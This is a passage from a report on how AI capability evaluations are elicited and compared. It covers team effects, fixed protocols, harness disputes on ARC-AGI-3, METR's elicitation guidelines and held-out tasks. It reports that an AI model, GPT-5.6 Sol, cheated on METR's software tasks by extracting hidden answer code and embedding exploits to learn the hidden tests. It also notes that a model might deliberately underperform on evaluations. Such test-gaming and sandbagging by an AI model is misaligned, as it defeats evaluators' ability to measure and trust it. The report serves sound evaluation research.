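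On general benchmarks, outside evaluators match developers more easily when the test is simple. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reproduced the developer's result on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. On the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 74% using a standard ReAct agent with a budget of 500,000 tokens, weighted by token type. It warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because prompts, scaffolds and token budgets differ. Reproducing a multiple-choice result is therefore good evidence that the model is running properly but weak evidence that a team has elicited an agent well.

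A disagreement between a developer and an outsider may also have little to do with elicitation. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro matched leading US models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put the gap at about eight months. The two used different benchmarks. DeepSeek chose which ones to report, while CAISI committed in advance to a set that included non-public tests.

### Many analysts, one dataset

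Studies in other fields have compared far more teams. In a many-analyst study, researchers give independent teams the same data and question, then compare their answers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known case in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

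Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, gave 164 teams the same financial trading data and asked them to test the same hypotheses. The "nonstandard error" is the variation in estimates that arises because researchers make different choices, as distinct from the ordinary standard error, which measures uncertainty from sampling. It was sizeable and participants underestimated it, though it shrank when teams revised their work after peer feedback.

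Evaluators may make the same mistake, so their own judgement that another team would do no better is no substitute for having a second team try. METR's guidelines ask for this judgement.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave brain scans from 108 people to 70 teams, who tested nine hypotheses about which areas were active during a gambling task. No two teams analysed the scans in exactly the same way. On average, about 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on whether a hypothesis was supported. Some teams produced similar intermediate maps of brain activity but reached different conclusions. In an AI evaluation, teams with similar transcripts could likewise disagree about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

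Teams can also get different results without making different choices. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites a study that reran the code of 168 research teams on the same raw data and reproduced their exact results only 52% of the time. The pilot's disagreement over GSM8K was a similar execution problem.

A team's aims can affect its conclusions too. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents analyse three datasets under different instructions, in nearly 5,000 runs. Agents told to search hard for supporting evidence were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to endorse the hypothesis than agents told that it was implausible. Merely telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made much less difference. Human teams may respond less strongly to incentives than agents do to instructions, but an evaluation team that wants a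 low score can easily get one by stopping its work on elicitation early.

Many-analyst studies are only partly comparable to AI evaluations, because every team in them starts with the same data. Evaluation teams produce their own data by running the model, so their scores also differ because of chance and faulty equipment. The fraud and leakage tests were closer to a many-analyst study, because several judges assessed the same transcripts.

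Unlike the teams that studied football referees, evaluation teams can often check whether a success is real. Nobody could look up the true answer about referees, so nine dissenting teams left real doubt. If one team gets the model to break into a server and nine other teams fail, the model can break into that server, provided the transcript shows no cheating. Taking a majority vote would underestimate the model's ceiling.

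### Repeatability and reproducibility

Laboratories that test materials such as blood, steel or drinking water face the same problem and study it with interlaboratory trials. An organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories, and each measures its portion several times using the same written method. The international standard for these trials, ISO 5725, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements by the same laboratory with the same equipment over a short period. Reproducibility is the agreement between measurements by different laboratories, with different staff and equipment.

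Both follow from the variance components introduced earlier. For a single run of one model by each team:

repeatability standard deviation = √(run-to-run error)

reproducibility standard deviation = √(team component + interaction + run-to-run error)

In the worked example, the team component was 56 and the remainder was 12. If 9 of that remainder is run-to-run error and 3 is interaction, the repeatability standard deviation is √9 = 3 points and the reproducibility standard deviation is √(56 + 9 + 3) = 8.2 points. For each, 95% of the differences between two results should be within 1.96 × √2 times the standard deviation. Two runs by the same team would usually fall within about 8 points of each other, while runs by two different teams could easily differ by 20.

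Error bars in AI evaluations usually describe something closer to repeatability. In the pilot, the UK and US institutes reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points on SQuAD 2.0, but their scores were 9.4 points apart. Each margin may have fairly described the uncertainty in that institute's own procedure, but readers could not use either one to predict what another institute would find.

An open model suits this kind of trial because every team can download an identical copy. With a closed model, the organiser would need to confirm that the developer gave each team the same version with the same safeguards.

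The analogy to interlaboratory trials is weaker when teams choose their own elicitation. In those trials, laboratories follow one written method and try to minimize differences between them. Independent evaluation teams are useful partly because they try different methods. A large spread in their results may mean that some teams made mistakes or that one found a better way to use the model.

High results also need different treatment than in an interlaboratory trial, where the organiser investigates a laboratory whose result is far from the rest and may exclude it from the calculation. An unusually high score may be the most important result in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Many common faults, such as broken tools, refusals and small token budgets, lower scores, so the average across teams can be well below what the model can do. The organiser still has to investigate the high score,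 because leaked answers and lenient scoring raise scores.

### Has anyone run the full design?

No published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to have had several teams each test the same several models using elicitation they developed themselves. The joint hacking exercise involved several institutes and two models, but the institutes shared a setup and didn't publish separate scores. The pilot reported separate scores, and the prompts for one test were written independently, but it covered only one model and no dangerous tasks. The ExploitBench comparison covers two models and a dangerous capability, but nobody planned it as an experiment, and one side probably combines the work of more than one team.

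The size of the team effect on dangerous-capability scores is therefore unknown, and so is how much it varies between models. The 5-to-10-point gaps in these cases show that the effects can be large enough to matter, but the gaps come from a few comparisons that people noticed or chose to publish.

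## When does a fixed protocol make models comparable?

A fixed protocol is one elicitation procedure, set in advance and applied unchanged to every model. It makes models comparable if it brings out each model's ability to about the same degree. If it suits one model better than another, an evaluator can follow it correctly and still rank the two in the wrong order.

### Why evaluators fix the protocol

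When every team follows the same procedure, differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets no longer affect how their scores compare. But the teams need to share the software itself, because written instructions allow small variations, like those that made the institutes' mathematics scores differ in the November 2024 pilot.

A fixed protocol also takes less work and computing than a crossed design. With four teams and three models, a crossed design requires the evaluators to prepare and run twelve pairings. A fixed protocol with one team requires only three, and each later model adds only the computing and the time to check the transcripts.

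Outsiders can also repeat and audit the result. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks for AI, runs its tests with open-source code. For each new model, it writes a settings file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. It publishes recordings of the runs on its newest benchmark. An academic panel reviews its testing policy, but not each result.

A fixed protocol suits questions about gaps between groups of models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on the institute's own cyber evaluations. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a different team had tested each group, better elicitation of the open models could have narrowed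 the gap by the same amount. Even with one team, the estimate depends on the tests suiting open and closed models equally well.

### The equal-service assumption

The equal-service assumption is that the protocol serves all models equally well. In the statistical model introduced earlier, this means that the interaction between model and protocol is negligible. When one protocol tests models A and B, the gap between their scores is:

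gap = (model effect of A − model effect of B) + (interaction of A − interaction of B) + run-to-run error

The protocol's general tendency to give high or low scores cancels out, but its interaction with each model does not. These invented scores show what can happen:

| | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 30% | 64% | 47% |
| Lead of model A (points) | +10 | −14 | −2 |

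Averaged over both protocols, B is 2 points ahead. Protocol 1 shifts the comparison 12 points in A's favour, which gives A a 10-point lead. Protocol 2 shifts it 12 points in B's favour. An evaluator who has only protocol 1 can't detect this shift. They could repeat the evaluation a hundred times and would only measure A's lead more precisely, and an auditor who reran the code would get the same result.

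The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly for the ranking to be correct. If B's average lead were 30 points instead of 2, a 12-point shift would not change the ranking, although the size of the gap would still be wrong. Even if the assumption did hold exactly, it would only make comparisons between models valid. A protocol that lowered every model's score by the same amount would rank the models correctly but underestimate what each could do.

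### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous capability, but a recent dispute over it was about this assumption. Models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions they need compared with human testers. ARC Prize originally used one system prompt and no custom harnesses because, The Decoder reports, it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence that went into a task-specific system. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

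OpenAI challenged the setup in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

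OpenAI reran the public games with two general settings from its own interface. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that testing with these features better matches real use, because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its products.

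ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways when it came out in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the model's developer designed. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by amount of reasoning requested, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

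| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap (points) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
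| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores with each harness. At the same reasoning effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to about 80 points. Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the other, so even a conclusion about the value of extra reasoning depends on the harness. ARC Prize's policy is to report single runs, not averages, so chance may explain some of the irregularities, such as the Standard score being higher with no reasoning than with low effort.

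ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every developer's model uses the same interface, which contains all the information needed to solve each game. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions. In its view, the Provider Adapter score instead measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

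Mixing scores from the two harnesses badly inflates the gap between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

Even an identical interface can put some models at a disadvantage. If one developer's models rely more on retained reasoning than another's, a harness that discards it will hold them back more. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings are acceptable if every customer can use them, but harnesses made for the benchmark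 are not. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make the comparison unequal, but said he would accept this if the settings and costs are clear.

The results don't establish that the official harness ranked the models wrongly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it, well ahead of Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's 38.3% would put Sol first, but that figure comes from the public games, while the other two come from a restricted set. By vendors' own accounts, Opus 5 also does far better with other software. NVIDIA claims 100% inside an agent system called AVO, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for a general-purpose harness. A fair test of the ranking would run Sol and Opus 5 with both harnesses on the same games.

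Hacking tests raise the same problem. Booz Allen (2026), a US defence contractor, scored models on their ability to attack a real network and concluded that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 with a score of 13. When Booz Allen paired it with an attack harness, it rivalled Claude Mythos Preview, which had been 67 points ahead. Whether the original ranking was wrong depends on how much the same harness would help the other 17 models. Booz Allen has not tested the Chinese or open models with optimised harnesses, so some of them may be badly misplaced in its table.

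### Scoring rules belong to the protocol

A protocol also has to define what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

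METR calculated Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last figure is far beyond the range its tasks can measure, and leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

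Each rule depends on an assumption about what Sol would have done without cheating. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate its ability. Leaving the attempt out assumes that Sol would have done about as well on that task as on similar ones, although a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting it as a success treats finding a hole in the test as equivalent to doing the work. That might be reasonable in a test of hacking, but finding a hole is little evidence of whether a model can write a long program.

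The choice of rule also affects some models more than others. All three rules give the same result for a model that never cheats, but Sol's highest figure is more than 20 times its lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 71 hours, Sol's horizon would be about six times Opus 4.6's, unless Opus 4.6's figure also rose under that rule. Applying the same scoring rule to every model can therefore still violate the equal-service assumption.

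METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats. A protocol therefore needs to fix what evaluators tell the model about forbidden methods and how they detect and score cheating.

### What to hold equal

"The same conditions" can mean several different things, and each answers its own question.

| Held equal | Question answered | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
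| Scaffold | Which model works best in this software? | How well the software suits each model |
| Tokens | Which model does most with the same amount of text? | The price of that text |
| Money | What can someone with this budget get from each model? | The number of tokens and attempts |
| Engineering hours | How far does each model get after equal work by a competent team? | The team's experience and the developer's help |
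| Best available scaffold | What is the most that anyone has achieved with each model? | How many people have tried |

Using the same scaffold for every model suits a company that wants to replace the model in an existing product, but evaluators still have to choose other settings, such as reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window limited that model to "high" reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3. On the Standard harness, Astra leads Opus 5 by 32.5 points when Astra runs at maximum effort, but by 24.6 when both run at "high". Even then, "high" may mean quite different amounts of reasoning at the two companies.

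Equal token limits and equal spending limits can favour different models. The Next Web reports that Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's, so a budget that buys 10 million tokens from Sol buys only 4 million from Astra. Yet Astra costs only 75% more per task at maximum effort, which suggests that it uses about 30% fewer tokens. A token limit that is ample for Astra might therefore stop Sol before it finishes a task.

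Attackers have budgets, so money is the more natural measure for a question about them. Using money can also change which elicitation looks best. With a limit of $20,000 per run, four of Astra's six Provider Adapter runs would qualify, all scoring above 98%, and none of the Standard runs would. But prices change, and the cost of an open model depends on who runs it, so the evaluator has to record the prices and the date.

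Spending equal engineering hours on each model would avoid the uneven scaffold tuning in METR's time-horizon work, but hours are a crude measure of effort. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness for outside assessors, and Chollet describes long discussions with OpenAI about how best to test its models. A team that gets this kind of help from one developer and not another may elicit much more capability from the first developer's model in the same number of hours.

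Using the best available scaffold for each model comes closest to measuring its maximum capability, but popular models attract more attempts to build one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results from anyone's harness, and scores on the public games range from 5.2% to 95.3% across just a few entries. The 95.3% came from a harness in which ARC Prize deliberately included as much human intelligence as possible. Such a score mostly reflects the work of the people who wrote the harness. It could still matter in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker with one known target can write software for that target.

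Comparing models with the best scaffold can also fail to separate them. If the vendors' claims for Opus 5 hold up, it and Astra both reach about 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the right software, so that comparison can't show which is better.

### How a protocol ages

A protocol that suits all models equally when it is written may stop doing so as training methods change. For example, showing a model only a short record of its past moves does little harm if the model doesn't rely on its earlier reasoning. But newer models trained to build on that reasoning over hundreds of steps lose reasoning they need, so their scores understate their abilities more than older models' scores do.

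Spending limits also become outdated. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more, and the most expensive cost nearly five times the limit. Strict enforcement would have excluded the model.

Tasks can leak or become too easy. ARC Prize has to send its restricted games to developers' servers, so it requires developers to agree not to keep the data. It also watches for a narrowing gap between scores on public and restricted tasks, which could mean that developers' models have been exposed to the restricted set. It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

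When an evaluator updates the protocol, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. To make them comparable, the evaluator can run several older models under both versions. If the new version raises all their scores by about the same amount, a simple adjustment is enough. If the gains differ widely, no single adjustment will work, and the old protocol probably elicited some models' capabilities more fully than others'.

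### Testing the assumption on a sample of models

An evaluator can check the equal-service assumption without running a full crossed design on every model. The evaluator picks a few models that differ in developer, age and style of training, and runs each with the fixed protocol and again with one or two credible alternatives. The evaluator then checks whether the gaps between models stay the same when the protocol changes.

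Starace's experiment on GAIA shows how to test whether scaffolds help all models equally. Starace fitted one logistic mixed model in which each scaffold had the same effect on every AI model and another in which the effect could vary. The second fitted significantly better, however Starace treated the crashed attempts. On the harder questions, planner-actor-rater outperformed ReAct for all three Anthropic models but not for those from Google and OpenAI. Testing only Anthropic models could therefore have made the scaffold's benefit look universal.

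On the harder questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fourth and Claude Haiku 4.5 last with every scaffold, but the order at the top was less stable. GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3 points with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini led by 4 with planner-then-executor, though differences that small could be chance. Starace also cites a broader study by Ndzomga (2026), with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. With so many configurations, most pairs may be far enough apart in score for their order to hold, so the finding is of little help in comparing two leading models with similar scores.

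A test that finds no significant interaction doesn't prove that the assumption holds, because the sample may be too small to detect one. It is better to decide in advance how large a change in the gap would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. In the invented example, the gap between A and B changes by 24 points between protocols. If each score comes from one run on 200 tasks, with the noise variance of about 12 estimated earlier, the change has a standard error of √(4 × 12), or 6.9 points, and a 95% margin of about 14. One run of each pairing is enough to detect a change of 24 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about eight runs of each pairing.

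The next model may differ from every model in the sample, so evaluators also have to check its transcripts for signs of trouble. OpenAI found the problem with Sol by examining its attempts, in which the model dwelled on each action and made little progress. Frequent refusals, an unusual rate of cheating or many attempts that run out of tokens should prompt a second test with different elicitation, although the protocol is no longer fixed once the evaluator adapts it to one model.

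### Declaring and justifying assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation should require AI developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would have to stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

They list three main assumptions for existing models: that the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the real dangerous ones, and that the elicitation is adequate. They list seven more for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to act.

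How much elicitation is adequate depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify assuming that elicitation is adequate if evaluators have more access to the model than attackers will. For example, evaluators could fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For harm by a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption, because evaluators would have to get close to the limit of the model's abilities and the model might deliberately underperform.

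Their list doesn't include equal service because they assess whether a model is safe, not how models rank. Evaluators who publish a ranking could declare equal service in the same way, by naming the models and alternative protocols they used to test it and the largest interaction their data allow. This goes further than Chollet's condition of clear settings and costs, which lets readers see how the conditions differ but not how much the difference matters. ARC Prize labelled both of Astra's scores on the day of release, but the misleading comparison with Sol still spread.

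The requirement to stop is much more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability, yet they believe developers can't currently justify many of them. A regulator who adopted the full proposal might therefore have to halt such development immediately. Those who find that too drastic could still adopt the proposal's narrower rule that nobody should use a low score as evidence of safety without justifying the elicitation behind it.

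Independent review would also need firmer arrangements than it often has now. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR reports that their review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It also warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

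## What can be fixed in advance when elicitation must respond to the model?

Evaluators can decide in advance how much elicitation work each model will get, which methods they may use, when the work will stop and which tasks will produce the reported score. They can't specify the whole procedure if the best one depends on how the model behaves, so the final prompts and scaffolds may differ between models, but evaluators will have chosen them by the same rules.

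### Why a complete plan fails

A new model may fail with software that suited most earlier ones. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) covers tests of an open Chinese model that tended to repeat the same action. The evaluators' basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but poorly for this one. Performance improved significantly with Triframe, a more complicated scaffold in which the model proposes six actions at each step, scores them and takes the best. The evaluators also ran the model through an outside hosting service and couldn't rely on the model's own format for calling tools, so they told it to write its commands as marked blocks of text.

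Evaluators often find useful changes to their elicitation by reading transcripts. When METR tested GPT-4o in 2024, the agent sometimes filled its output with blank space, and in one run this broke a tool call and ruined the attempt. Simple error handling would fix that, but an evaluator who saw only the score wouldn't know to add it.

An expert's questions to a model are even harder to script. A biologist testing its knowledge of a laboratory method reads each answer before choosing the next question, and may press on a vague step or give up on an unpromising line of questioning. A fixed list of questions would remove much of the expert's skill from the test. METR's example evaluation protocol notes that evaluators who work interactively can adapt the test to a model's strengths and weaknesses, whereas it is harder to write generic tests and say how to interpret them ahead of time.

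But adapting the test can bring back the confounding that a fixed protocol is meant to prevent, because evaluators may put more work into one model than another.

### METR's guidelines

METR's 2024 guidelines set rules for elicitation work but do not prescribe the prompts or tools. Evaluators start with a set of development tasks and a set of test tasks. They may study the development tasks as much as they like and change the agent to do better on them, but they score the agent on the test tasks.

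Evaluators begin with basic elicitation, fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. The agent must at least be able to reason in writing, run commands and see the results, and handle tasks too long for its context window. It shouldn't be noticeably worse at basic skills than earlier models.

Evaluators then run the agent on the development tasks and work out why it failed. A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot the failure, and the model usually errs in the same direction each time, for example by assuming that tasks are easier than they are. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix for the current task, but that fix might cause problems on others.

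| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on development tasks | Treatment on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Fix or patch every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make an honest attempt to fix it | Leave as a failure |
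| Trade-off | The browsing tool can't read one unusual website | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch this type | Leave as a failure, unless the evaluators decided to patch this type |

Evaluators repeat this cycle until they have dealt with every spurious failure. They must also address all the major types of failure, or at least the top five causes if new ones keep emerging. Then they run the test tasks.

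Several checks guard against mistakes and manipulation. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to confirm that each remaining failure has an explanation and is in the right category. If the agent scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluators may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks. Evaluators may exclude or rerun faulty attempts, but if doing so significantly lowers the score, the guidelines treat the drop as evidence of gaming. That rule protects against a developer who wants a low score, but it doesn't keep two models' scores comparable, because a team could still fix many failures for one model and few for the other.

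When the evaluators declare at the end that another team is unlikely to do much better, they mean only that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Another team might still try a hundred strategies and, within a week, find one that brings large gains. Ideally, another team does try, and someone later compares the evaluators' projections with what agents built on the model achieve.

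METR presented the guidelines as informed guesswork. It had not confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are distinct, or that they respond to further work as expected. It also acknowledged that the procedure takes a lot of labour and can err in either direction. Evaluators will overestimate the model if they class a real failure as spurious, and underestimate it if they class a spurious failure as real.

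### The categories in practice

METR tried the classification on 152 failed attempts by an agent built on GPT-4o. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each. Of these, 78 (51%) seemed spurious, 68 (45%) real and 6 (4%) trade-offs.

To test whether spurious failures were as easy to overcome as they looked, the evaluators chose ten attempts in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. They rewound each attempt to that point, resampled the agent's action until it avoided the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten attempts then succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, which the guidelines would probably class as another spurious failure.

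This experiment shows why it matters how evaluators treat spurious failures. Suppose an agent solves 40% of the test tasks and half of its failures are spurious. If the evaluators count all the spurious failures as successes, the score rises to 70%. If they instead fix the fault and let the agent continue, and four in ten of those attempts succeed, the score rises only to 52%. Ten attempts with one kind of mistake aren't enough to derive a general correction, but a team should choose its treatment before it sees the test results and use the same one for every model.

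Later evaluations kept the separate task sets but varied in how much effort went into elicitation. For DeepSeek-V3, METR developed the scaffold on one set of tasks and tested the model on 83 others. It did less elicitation for AI research because it had no spare tasks of that kind to develop on, and improvements made on its general development tasks didn't carry over well. It also spent less time on this model than on others. METR speculates in its summary that much more elicitation wouldn't significantly change the results, but later in the report it speculates that basic training to act as an agent could significantly increase the model's abilities. Evaluators who declare that another team would do no better may be relying on equally uncertain judgement.

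In mid-2025, METR reported spending roughly one workday on each of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than on some earlier models. Reporting the time spent at least lets readers see that the effort was unequal.

### AISI's checklist and the three-way split

AISI's elicitation checklist treats elicitation more explicitly as an experiment. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test material from leaking into development. They report changes that didn't help as well as those that did, so that colleagues don't repeat the unhelpful ones. The checklist also covers fixing egregious failures, making sure the agent uses its tools properly, and trying all the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms and has set up a working group to coordinate them.

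The government institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since published guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting the tasks three ways, citing AISI's protocol. Its suggested starting point is two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The guidance mainly concerns question-and-answer tests, but much of it also applies to agents.

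When a task set is small, this split leaves few tasks for the final score. Cybench has 40 hacking tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left. With ten tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and according to the guidance, the absolute number of tasks available for exploration and tuning is usually what matters. A team could instead tune the agent on older public tasks and save all 40 for the final score. However, the improvements might not carry over, and in the AI research tests of DeepSeek-V3, improvements from tuning largely didn't.

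### How choosing the best variant inflates a score

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The score goes up even if the tuning achieves nothing.

Suppose a team writes ten prompts that all work equally well. With each prompt, the model has a 40% chance of solving any task. The team runs every prompt once on the same 50 tasks. Some will score above 40% by luck and others below, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 60 / 50), or 6.9 points. On average, the highest of ten such scores is about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

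expected best score = 40 + 1.54 × 6.9 = 51%

If the team reports the winner's score, it will overstate the model's success rate by about 11 points. On new tasks, the winning prompt would average 40% again. The inflation grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Equally good variants tried | Expected best score on 50 tasks | Expected best score on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
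| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 46% | 43% |
| 10 | 51% | 45% |
| 30 | 54% | 47% |

Uneven effort turns this error into a false difference between models. If the team tries ten prompts on a new model and only one on an equally capable older model, the new one will appear to lead by about 11 points.

A prompt can win on the 50 tasks through luck or because it contains a hint that happens to suit them. Running it again on the same tasks would remove only the effect of luck. Testing it on held-out tasks, which the team doesn't use until the final run, deals with both problems. Evaluators who follow METR's advice to use the best-performing version of an agent therefore need to choose it on the development tasks.

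When an evaluator wants to know the most a model can do, one genuine success is enough, whichever prompt produced it. The evaluator can report the share of tasks solved with at least one prompt, but has to state that the model had ten attempts at each task. In this example, that share would be over 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰), although no prompt had a success rate above 40%.

### Fixing the process

A plan can leave the prompts and tools open while fixing the process that produces them. The commitments in this table are invented examples.

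| Part of the plan | Example of a commitment |
|---|---|
| Effort budget | Two engineers for five working days and $10,000 of computing per model |
| Permitted methods | Any prompt, tool or scaffold, and fine-tuning on development tasks |
| Stopping rule | Stop after five days, or after two days in a row that each add less than 2 points on the development tasks |
| Held-out tasks | 60 tasks that the engineers don't see before the final run |
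| Log | Every variant tried, its score, and the reason for keeping or dropping it |
| Final analysis | Number of runs, scoring rule, treatment of refusals and bugs, and method for comparing the models |

The engineers can still spend their five days as they like. One model may need a new tool, and another may need a prompt that stops it from giving up early.

The log lets readers see whether a score came from the first variant or the thirtieth, and whether the team gave up on one model sooner than on another. *Evaluation Cards* includes related items in its reporting template, covering how evaluators separated their task sets, how they protect and refresh the held-out tasks, and how they controlled for differences in effort.

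Once the engineers have seen the held-out results, those tasks can no longer serve as a clean test of later changes. If the final run exposes a serious bug, the team can fix it and report the scores from before and after. Any further tuning needs new held-out tasks.

The final analysis needs its own stopping rule for repeated runs. Under METR's example protocol, evaluators who want to show that a model is below a threshold can rerun all the tasks until the 95% interval lies entirely below it, but they have to correct for stopping early. Without the correction, each new look at the data increases the chance that an interval will fall below the threshold by luck. If the model's true score is exactly at the threshold, a single 95% interval will fall entirely below it about 2.5% of the time. If the team looks five times, after equal batches of runs, the chance that at least one interval will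 fall entirely below it is about 7%.

Evaluators can write all of this before they receive the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work on the model begins. But a surprising result may show that the evaluation needs to change. METR warns that developers who redesign an evaluation after their model crosses a threshold may face intense pressure to build one that gives the answer they want, so independent experts should scrutinise the new version.

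### Plotting score against effort

A score after five days of work doesn't show whether a sixth day would have helped. To find out, evaluators can save the agent at intervals, run every saved version on the held-out tasks at the end, and plot the scores against the effort spent. These scores are invented:

| Days of work | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 36% | 39% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 29% | 38% | 47% |

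Model A leads by 7 points after two days of work, but model B leads by 7 after eight. A's last four days added only 1 point, so 40% is probably close to the most this team can get from it with these methods. B gained 9 points each time the effort doubled and shows no sign of levelling off, so its 47% is a lower bound. AISI interprets any score this way if its curve is still rising when the evaluation stops.

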